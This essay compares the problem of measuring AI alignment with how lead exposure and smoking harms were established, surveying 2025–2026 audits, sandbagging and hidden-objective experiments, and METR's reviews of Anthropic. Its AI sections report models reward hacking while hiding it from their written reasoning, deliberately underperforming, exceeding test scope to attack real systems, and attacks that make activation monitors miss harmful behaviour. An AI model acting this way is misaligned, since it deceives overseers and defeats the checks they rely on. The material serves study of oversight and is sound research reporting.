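The error can make a model look worse than it is as well as better, unlike stray lead in a laboratory, which always raised the reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. The models were told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it and they were online. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it would in ordinary work.

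### Google's damaged instrument

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it for signs that a model has noticed it is being tested or is planning something it should not do. This works only while the model writes down what it is actually doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. In that release, in October 2026, Google disclosed a training run in which the written reasoning stopped being a reliable record of what the model was doing.

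In one Google training run, the model engaged in reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task as intended. Google meant to penalize the shortcuts, but the grader could accidentally see the model's written reasoning too, so the model also lost marks for mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

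Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have reported a large improvement. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. This estimate is rough because a suspicious-looking solution is not always a hack. In Google's comparison run, where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

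The run was small and didn't produce a released model, but similar mistakes may not be rare. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August report, has a section about the company exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

When a developer trains a model against a signal of misbehaviour, on purpose or by accident, the signal can fade while the misbehaviour continues. An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether this has happened, so an auditor needs the training records to judge how far to trust the model's reasoning.

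### What could serve as a blank

The nearest AI equivalent of a chemist's blank is to run the entire test on a model without the flaw and count the false positives.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Jordan Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform in certain conditions, leaving the others honest for comparison. A second team tried to identify the sandbaggers but could not do so reliably. Its most effective method was to train each model a little further on the task, which brought out the sandbaggers' hidden ability. But this training also improved some of the honest models, which made them look like sandbaggers. If the experiment had included only sandbaggers,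 the method would have seemed much better than it was.

Such a blank covers one flaw at a time, because nobody has a model that everyone accepts as fully aligned. Using another company's current model as the clean comparison could repeat Kehoe's mistake in Dayton, where he counted men who worked in a lead plant as unexposed. Developers train their models on much the same text by similar methods, so the models may well share flaws.

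### Models with planted flaws

A chemist checks an instrument by measuring a sample whose content is known. AI researchers can check an alignment audit in a similar way, by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking people who do not know what it is to find it.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even when users would like its answers less. They first trained it on invented documents describing dozens of odd biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on many of these biases and to avoid admitting what it was doing. The model also began to act on biases that appeared only in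 the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of scoring well.

Four teams had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result fits the lesson of Google's accident, since the successful teams got much of their evidence from searching the training data.

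Later work used AI systems as the auditors. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that an agent built on Claude found the root of the same model's behaviour in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many attempts. In *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues expanded the test from a single planted objective to 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Success depended heavily on the training method. Auditors found behaviours more easily when the models had learned them from invented documents rather than from examples of the behaviour, and training a model to resist confessing made its behaviour harder to find.

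These rates probably overstate how well auditors would detect a flaw that arose by itself during ordinary training. In the experiments, auditors know that there is something to find. The flaw comes from a particular batch of training data, often still in the files, and its designers could describe it in a sentence. A natural flaw might have no single source, and might appear only in situations that nobody had thought of. But it could also be easier to find in one respect, because researchers train many of the experimental models to conceal the planted flaw, and a natural one may not be concealed.

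Patterson could rely on his spike because the added lead behaved almost exactly like the lead already in the sample. Nobody has yet shown that a planted objective behaves like a natural one. Missing a planted flaw is therefore stronger evidence that a method is unreliable than finding one is that it works. A method that misses planted flaws should not be trusted to rule out natural ones.

### Two organisations, one model

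In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. This is the closest thing in AI to the two laboratories' comparison of tuna. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one set of factual tests, and that its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

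Having rival companies test each other's models was useful because rivals have a motive to find each other's faults. But the companies used different tests, so if their results for a model had disagreed, nobody could have told whether one company had measured badly or they had measured different things.

An accident in 2026 allowed a closer comparison. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this in August, and in October Anthropic published its own examination of the runs alongside an independent report. This time the two analyses concerned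 the same behaviour. However, a second reading of a transcript can only check how someone interpreted it, not whether another laboratory would have got the same result.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Having one assessor makes the companies easier to compare, but any blind spot in METR's methods would affect all four assessments.

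### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report comes closest so far to a formal argument about the alignment of a leading developer's AI systems. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low; in February it had rated the risk as very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that a severe and pervasive flaw unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

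METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages but did neither.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought the low rating was correct on balance, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

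Reporting only that an outside evaluator agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would omit most of these details. A model's inability to do much damage is little evidence of what it would try to do, and it becomes less reassuring as models improve. A claim to have solved alignment concerns highly capable systems, so it cannot rely on this argument. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, used similar reasoning. It accepted a risk rating of very low partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but found several of the supporting claims weak.

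### How much an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes regular third-party audits, in which an outside body with access to non-public information examines a developer's safety claims. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. Depending on the audit, they would have access to the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. Findings would expire when the facts behind them change, since a company can alter a model within days of an audit.

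The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it for frontier developers in general. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. An audit at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. So no existing audit could rule out what the tobacco companies did, which was to make public claims that their own files contradicted.

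Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain if audits became standard. But their description of current practice matches METR's own experience at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model, and it did not try to assess alignment in its summary. By November it had much more material to examine. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), are about how much AI is speeding up AI research.

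| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, Claude Opus 5.5 | The model, for ten business days, among other evidence | Could review and edit; METR approved the final version | Alignment not assessed |
| October, misalignment risk | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk probably low, mainly because of limited capability |
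| November, AI research and development | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

In November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Deeper access gave METR better grounds for its conclusions but made them harder for readers to check.

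In October, three weeks before those reviews came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out terms that look better as written, giving a METR team much the same access as an employee. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This looks close to the access AAL-2 requires, but the arrangement is voluntary and covers one company.

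Government institutes can have technical access that ordinary customers lack. For example, AISI tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. Such testing helps an institute find out what a model can do, but it does not provide the training records or internal discussions that an alignment audit needs.

### Who pays the examiner

AI evaluators have fewer other sources of funding than Patterson had. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. When it announced this arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic has also written that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. How well Accenture meets the second condition depends on how important the contract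 is to its finances.

METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many friends in the industry, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would often have to step aside.

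METR's published judgments are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and the October review was also critical. But these judgments don't resolve the concern about authority, because a company that disliked such findings could stop cooperating, and no other evaluator would take over METR's access.

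Brundage and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of financial ties between auditors and AI companies, standard terms that would stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods for staff who move between the two, and a body that audits the auditors, like the one the United States has for company accounts. None of this would require new science, so it would be the easiest part of the measurement problem to fix.

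### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. If it succeeded, it would provide a second way to measure alignment that does not depend on the model behaving naturally in a test. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a brain scan and hoped that the field could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, disagreed within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thought the methods were worth having as one safeguard among several, but saw no way to be sure that they had not missed something.

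Some teams in the hidden-objective experiment used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of parts that people can often label. They found parts that responded to the biases of reward models. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 suppressed internal activity associated with being tested and observed how the model's behaviour changed, which arguably no behavioural test could do.

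But in *AuditBench*, the AI auditor did best with tools that only questioned the model in varied ways, and tools that worked well by themselves often did not help the auditor find the hidden behaviour. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024) attacked monitors that read a model's internal activity. In one case, the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor caught fell from 100% to zero, while most of the attacks still succeeded. Harmful behaviour therefore need not leave the internal traces that a monitor is built to detect. However, people made these attacks, so the result does not show that a model would disguise its internal activity on its own.

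Interpretability also depends partly on behavioural evidence. To build a detector for lying, researchers need examples of a model lying, and they usually get them from staged situations that the model may recognize. The detector may then learn to identify acting rather than lying. If developers trained a model to satisfy the detector, they could also make the detector less reliable, much as Google damaged its own view of Gemini's reasoning. For now, a sign of trouble inside a model is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

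### When AI systems produce the evidence

AI systems already do much of the examining, because people cannot read enough. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one a minute, eight hours a day, would have needed more than fifty years to get through the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

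Finding the known incidents again was a useful check, but four cases are too few to estimate reliably how many others the reviewer would miss. An earlier, smaller search had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained one of the four. Anthropic's staff found that set while assembling material for METR, so preparing for an outside audit improved the evidence before any auditor had read it.

The August risk report also contains a review of its own risk assessment by Claude. Claude can read everything and has no career at the company to protect, but the company whose argument it is judging also trained it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that models tend to rate their own writing above other writing that people consider equally good, and that this preference grows with a model's ability to recognize its own work. A subtler danger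 is that two related models could share a flaw, so that the reviewer misses the same bad habit as the model it is examining. Similarly, analysts working in the same leaded air would have agreed on a wrong figure for the lead in a fish.

Using a model from a different developer as the reviewer would help reduce favouritism, though perhaps not habits that all developers train into their models. Auditors can also add transcripts with planted misconduct to the set under review and count how many the AI reviewer catches, to estimate its error rate. As models take over more of the research at AI companies, the people who sign a claim about alignment may have read very little of the evidence for it. Testing the reviewer this way would then matter more than reading a sample of its conclusions.

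### No equivalent of lead per gram

Patterson and his critics disagreed about much, but they agreed on what they were measuring. An atom of lead is the same in a fish, a bone or a block of ice, and "nanograms per gram" means the same in every laboratory. Alignment has no such quantity. A rate of misbehaviour depends on which situations the tester chose and what the tester counts as misbehaviour, and one serious deception may matter more than a thousand small shortcuts.

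Alignment is difficult to measure independently with current methods. Anthropic's rating went from "very low" to "low", but neither term corresponds to a number that an outsider could measure again. A 2026 progress report from METR rates incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond its instructions and the other for how deceptive it was. These scales are more informative, but the ratings are still matters of judgment. Benchmarks do produce numerical scores, but Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that many benchmarks meant to assess harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. A developer could raise its score on such a benchmark just by building a more capable model.

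Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. More than a year later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it was hard to tell whether training had just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Cotra worries that people are making plans for auditors before there is anything definite to audit.

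Measuring alignment may not require a single number. Researchers could agree on narrower quantities, such as the share of shortcuts that a model takes without mentioning them on a fixed set of tasks, and several laboratories could measure the same model. Google's 36.4% is roughly this kind of figure, though it counts only the shortcuts that Google could detect. Until laboratories measure the same thing, they cannot discover that one of them is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Even good figures would describe only one model on the chosen tasks, whereas a claim to have solved alignment is about a method and the systems that developers will build with it.

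## How population studies showed harm from smoking and low-level lead

Clair Patterson's measurements could not show that lead made anyone ill. For that, researchers had to compare people who had more lead in their bodies with people who had less. They could not ethically make anyone smoke or swallow lead, so they studied the exposures people already had. They developed most of the methods in the 1950s by studying cigarettes and applied them to lead about twenty years later.

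### Working back from the disease

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. The Medical Research Council, which funds research with British government money, called a conference on the problem in February 1947, according to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of British public health. The researchers who took it up included the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill. Both smoked, and according to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*, they expected to find that road tar or car exhaust was the cause.

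Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, reported a case-control study, in which researchers ask people who have a disease (the cases) and similar people who don't (the controls) about their past. Such a study is quick because the cases already have the disease. Twenty London hospitals notified Doll and Hill of cancer patients, and four hospital social workers interviewed them. For each of 709 patients with lung cancer, the interviewers also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital.

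A case-control study cannot directly show how likely a smoker is to get lung cancer, because the researchers decide how many people with and without the disease to include. But it can compare odds. Among the men with lung cancer, 647 had smoked and 2 had not. Among the male controls, 622 had smoked and 27 had not. The odds ratio is therefore:

(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers. Doll and Hill did not calculate it, because nobody had yet worked out the method.

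The figure of 14 is uncertain because it depends on only two non-smokers with lung cancer. A third would have reduced it to about 9. The amount people smoked is stronger evidence. Of the male smokers with lung cancer, 26% had recently smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the male smokers in the control group.

The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doctors' mistakes made it possible to test this, because the interviewers had questioned 209 patients whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers had been exaggerating the smoking of supposed lung cancer patients, these 209 would have looked like heavy smokers too. Instead, after allowing for age and sex, Doll and Hill found that they had smoked about as much as the other patients without lung cancer. This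 suggests that little of the link between smoking and lung cancer came from how the interviews were done.

Some of the controls were in hospital with heart or lung diseases that Doll and Hill could not have recognized in 1950 as effects of smoking. These patients had probably smoked more than healthy people, which would have made the hazard look smaller than it was, but the effect of smoking was large enough to show anyway.

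Four other case-control studies appeared within nine months of the British one. The largest was by Ernst Wynder, a medical student with no training in statistics, and Evarts Graham, a well-known chest surgeon. They found that 51.2% of 605 men with lung cancer had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, against an estimated 19.1% of comparable hospital patients. Graham, who smoked heavily and at first saw no need for the study, gave up smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

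### Following people forward

Critics could still object that these studies relied on the memories of sick people. A cohort study avoids this problem by recording what healthy people are exposed to and then tracking who falls ill or dies.

Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors in 1951 to ask about their smoking. Doctors were easy to follow because they had to stay on the medical register to practise, and they were likely to get an accurate diagnosis if they became ill. In his review *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, Surgeon General Burney (1959) gives the results after four and a half years. Lung cancer had killed 84 of the male doctors aged 35 and over. Its annual death rate per 100,000 was 7 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers.

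The American Cancer Society, a charity, began a larger study in January 1952 under Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn. Its 22,000 volunteers recruited the participants and later reported whether each man was alive (Mendes, *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement*). Hammond and Horn got the death certificates of those who had died. After 44 months, lung cancer had killed 15 of the 32,392 men who had never smoked and 249 of the 63,332 who had smoked only cigarettes. The age-adjusted annual rates were 12.8 and 127.2 per 100,000. Hammond and Horn had both been heavy cigarette smokers but had switched to pipes by the time they presented their first results in June 1954.

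| Study | Design | People | Lung cancer risk of smokers, relative to non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wynder and Graham, 1950 | Case-control | 605 men with lung cancer, 882 other male patients | Nearly 7 |
| Doll and Hill, 1950 | Case-control | 709 patients with lung cancer, 709 without cancer | 14 (men) |
| British doctors, first four and a half years | Cohort | 40,701 doctors | About 7 for light smokers, 24 for heavy smokers (men) |
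| American Cancer Society, 44 months | Cohort | 187,783 men aged 50 to 69 | 10 |
| Holders of US government life insurance, two and a half years | Cohort | 249,000 people | About 10 |

The exact ratios are uncertain because so few non-smokers died of lung cancer. Burney quotes a ratio of 64 for the heaviest smokers in the American Cancer Society study. That figure counts only the best-documented cases of the main types of lung cancer, and only four of those cases were men who had never smoked. The agreement among the studies is more persuasive than any single figure. Case-control and cohort studies are prone to different errors, yet both found that smokers had many times the risk of non-smokers. The cohort studies also found that the risk was lower among people who had quit, and lowest among those who had quit longest ago.

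*Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reports fifty years of results from the British study of 34,439 male doctors, 25,346 of whom had died by 2001. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nearly 15 times the rate of lifelong non-smokers. Lung cancer accounted for less than half of the extra deaths among smokers, because smoking also causes heart disease and many other illnesses. Smoking eventually killed about half of persistent cigarette smokers. Researchers still greatly underestimated this risk in the 1980s because they had not yet followed any population of lifelong heavy smokers to the end of their lives.

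### Fisher's hidden trait

People choose whether to smoke, so smokers may differ from non-smokers in ways that nobody has measured. If one of those differences makes cancer more likely, smokers will get cancer more often than non-smokers even if cigarettes are harmless. Statisticians call this problem confounding, and a cohort study does not solve it.

Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, pressed the objection hardest. In letters to the *British Medical Journal* in 1957 and in *Cancer and Smoking*, he offered two other explanations for the association. The early stages of lung cancer might lead people to smoke, perhaps to relieve irritation, or some people's genes might make them more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. Doll and Hill had already answered the first explanation in 1950, when they found that the patients had always begun smoking before they had symptoms. They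 had also considered a common cause, but could not think of one that would produce both the habit and a cancer 20 to 50 years later.

In 1958, Fisher added evidence from German twins. Identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins, which suggested that genes influence smoking. He also pointed out that in Doll and Hill's own results, 61.6% of smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of smokers in the control group, so inhaling appeared to protect against lung cancer.

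Both points were weaker than they looked. The twin data were about smoking and did not show that the same genes cause lung cancer. The difference in inhaling disappeared when Doll and Hill compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients and adjusted for age and sex. Later studies generally found that risk rose with inhalation.

Joseph Berkson, another prominent statistician, thought it suspicious that the cohort studies linked smoking to so many unrelated diseases. He suggested that the studies might share a hidden bias, or that non-smokers might be robust people who look after themselves. The tobacco industry funded both Fisher and Berkson, according to *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report* (Alberg, Shopland and Cummings, 2014). Their objection still needed an answer, because a hidden trait could have explained the link and counting more cases would not have ruled it out.

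### Cornfield's inequality

The statistician Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors answered the objection without knowing what the hidden trait was. In *Smoking and lung cancer*, published in 1959 and reprinted fifty years later in the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, they calculated how common the trait would have to be among smokers to produce the whole association.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden trait multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by *k*. Let *p*₁ be the share of smokers who have the trait and *p*₀ the share of non-smokers who have it. If people without the trait have a risk of *a*, the average risk is *a*[1 + *p*₁(*k* − 1)] among smokers and *a*[1 + *p*₀(*k* − 1)] among non-smokers. The relative risk *r* is the first of these divided by the second:

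*r* = [1 + *p*₁(*k* − 1)] ÷ [1 + *p*₀(*k* − 1)]

As the trait becomes more dangerous and *k* grows, *r* rises toward *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀ but can never exceed it. Therefore:

*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀ ≥ *r*

If a hidden trait fully explains a relative risk of *r*, it must be at least *r* times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

The cohort studies found that smokers had about 9 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If 20% of non-smokers had the trait, it could explain a ratio of 9 only if at least 180% of smokers had it, which is impossible. A rarer trait could explain the ratio, but it would need to have a very large effect. If 10% of non-smokers and all smokers had it, it would have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by 81. Smokers would then have a risk of 81*a* and non-smokers an average risk of 9*a*, where *a* is the risk for people without the trait.

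The inequality shows that such a trait would have to be a more powerful cause of lung cancer than smoking appeared to be, and would have to match people's smoking habits very closely, though it does not prove that no such trait exists. As Alberg and colleagues point out, scores of studies had found no factor that came close. The rapid rise in lung cancer is also hard to explain by genes. Burney reports that the lung cancer death rate among white American men rose from 3.8 per 100,000 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956, and a population's genes do not change that much in 26 years.

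Cornfield and his co-authors accepted that there was more to learn about smoking, but they wrote that a doctrine of never judging the evidence until the last possible piece was in "would be a novel one for science". Robert Kehoe had used something close to that doctrine to keep leaded gasoline on the market for decades.

The argument works only because the relative risk was large. If a disease is 1.5 times as common in exposed people, a trait carried by 20% of unexposed people and as few as 30% of exposed people could explain the whole difference, provided the trait raised the risk of the disease enough. Ordinary differences in income or diet can be that large. This became a serious problem in lead research.

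### The Surgeon General's committee

By 1962 four expert groups in Britain and the United States had reviewed the evidence and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Surgeon General Burney had said much the same in 1959. The companies still called the question open. In 1962 Burney's successor, Luther Terry, set up another review, which some health campaigners regarded as a delaying tactic. But he designed it to make it hard for the industry to call the reviewers biased.

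Officials, health organisations and tobacco representatives drew up a list of about 150 scientists and physicians who had never taken a public position on smoking and health. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006) report in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* that medical associations, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, could each strike off any name without giving a reason. The committee had to include at least one person the industry had recommended, and it included two. Of the ten members, the only epidemiologist and the only statistician were both heavy smokers.

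The members met in secret from November 1962. Before reviewing the evidence, they agreed on five criteria for deciding whether an association was causal:

- consistency: different studies find the same association
- strength: the relative risk is large
- specificity: the exposure goes with a particular disease rather than with every disease
- timing: the exposure comes before the disease
- coherence: the association fits what else is known, including whether heavier exposure brings more disease

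The committee examined 29 case-control studies and 7 cohort studies of lung cancer, together with animal experiments and post-mortem findings. The cohort studies covered 1,123,000 men, more than half of whom were in two American Cancer Society studies. Across the seven cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. In its January 1964 report, the committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the evidence for women pointed the same way. It also said the hazard was serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action", but left others to decide what that should be.

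This procedure made the committee's verdict hard to dismiss as biased. The companies had been free to reject any member they distrusted, no member had a published opinion to defend, and some members smoked. The committee also did not attribute every associated disease to cigarettes. Nearly all the studies of esophageal and bladder cancer had found more cases among smokers, but the associations were weaker and the committee declined to call them causal.

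Parascandola and colleagues compared the committee's reasoning across four cancers and found that it relied mainly on the criteria of strength and coherence, and that for some cancers it apparently did not apply timing or specificity at all. No minutes of the committee's discussions survive, so nobody can check how the members weighed the evidence. The selection rule also excluded the people who knew the studies best, including Hammond and Wynder.

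Americans smoked an average of 4,345 cigarettes per person in 1963, up from 54 in 1900. Consumption then began a long decline, and the share of Americans who smoke has since fallen by more than half. More people also came to accept that smoking was harmful. Warning labels, advertising limits and other measures that followed the report also contributed to these changes. The health benefits came much later. Mendes reports that the death rate from lung cancer among American men did not peak until 1990, and had fallen by about 34% by the report's fiftieth anniversary.

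Twenty years after the verdict, tobacco-funded critics were still attacking the committee's method of reasoning.

### Lead in children's teeth

Lead was harder to study than smoking. Doctors mostly regarded a child as either poisoned or not, and looked for convulsions, colic or paralysis. A child who had lost a few IQ points would have none of these symptoms, and nobody could know what that child would have scored without the lead.

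Researchers also had no unexposed children to use as controls. Bellinger and Bellinger (2006), in a history of lead poisoning, describe a 1972 study in which the exposed children averaged 58 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood and the controls averaged 38. Some controls had as much as 55, a level at which doctors would now consider drugs to remove the lead. The exposed children did no worse than the controls, and the study's author blamed poor parenting and deprivation for the problems in both groups. But the study had compared two groups of lead-exposed children, much like Kehoe's comparison of workers in Dayton.

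Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician and psychiatrist, found a better way to measure long-term exposure to lead. Lead in blood mostly reflects exposure in recent months, but teeth store lead for years. He and his colleagues measured the lead in milk teeth shed by first- and second-grade children in two towns near Boston. None of the children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning.

The team published its results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979. The 58 children with high lead scored about 4.5 points lower on average on an IQ test than the 100 children with low lead, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the mother's intelligence and the family's social class. Teachers had also rated the classroom behaviour of more than 2,000 children without knowing their lead levels. The more lead children had, the more likely their teachers were to describe them as distractible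 or disorganised.

A difference of 4.5 IQ points matters much more across a whole population than in one child, where a parent could miss it. Bellinger and Bellinger calculate that lowering the average IQ from 100 to 95 would double the number of people who score 70 or below and halve the number who score 130 or above. Some critics dismissed an effect the size of 4.5 points as measurement error.

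Because the difference was small, Needleman was also more vulnerable to Fisher's kind of objection than the smoking researchers had been. Poor families were more likely to live among peeling paint and heavy traffic, and their children faced many other disadvantages. Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who had received research money from the lead industry, argued that he had not adequately controlled for these disadvantages. In 1983 a panel of advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the study neither supported nor refuted his conclusion. He reanalysed the data, and the agency later accepted the finding.

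In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Both had been expert witnesses for lead companies in a lawsuit. The University of Pittsburgh, where he then worked, cleared him of misconduct in 1992 after holding hearings, and federal investigators also cleared him in 1994. The reviewers found errors in the paper, and he published a correction, but the errors did not overturn the main result. By then the finding no longer depended on one study, because other researchers had found similar effects in other groups of children. Animal experiments had also produced similar effects, which differences in poverty or parenting could not explain.

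### The blood-lead survey of 1976 to 1980

Needleman's study linked lead in the body to lower scores but did not show where the lead came from, so the industry could still blame old paint.

A federal health survey measured the lead in the blood of a representative sample of Americans between 1976 and 1980, while refiners were reducing the lead in gasoline under new EPA rules. Annest, Pirkle and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980*, reported that the lead used in gasoline fell by about 50% and the average lead in people's blood by 37%.

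Blood lead fell in every part of the population and closely followed the decline in gasoline lead. This correlation alone did not prove that gasoline was the cause, because manufacturers were also beginning to take lead out of house paint and food cans. But if old paint had been the main source, the fall should have appeared mostly among young children in old houses. The drop of more than a third in four years was also far larger than anyone would expect if gasoline had made only a minor addition to a natural level, as Kehoe had maintained.

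An earlier chart by Barry Nussbaum, an analyst at the EPA, had already linked children's blood lead to gasoline. According to Mother Jones (2017), blood lead rose every summer, along with the lead from gasoline. Nobody had reason to think children were exposed to more paint in summer, so the agency attributed the peaks to extra driving. Later researchers traced them to lead that had settled in the soil and rises again as dust in dry weather, so the agency was right that gasoline was an important source, but its reasoning was partly wrong.

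This evidence came from a change in exposure that regulation had created. As long as almost everyone breathed leaded exhaust, nobody could observe what happened to people's blood without it. The EPA had acted partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that reduce smog. If it had waited for proof that gasoline was a major source of lead in blood, the most convincing proof might never have appeared.

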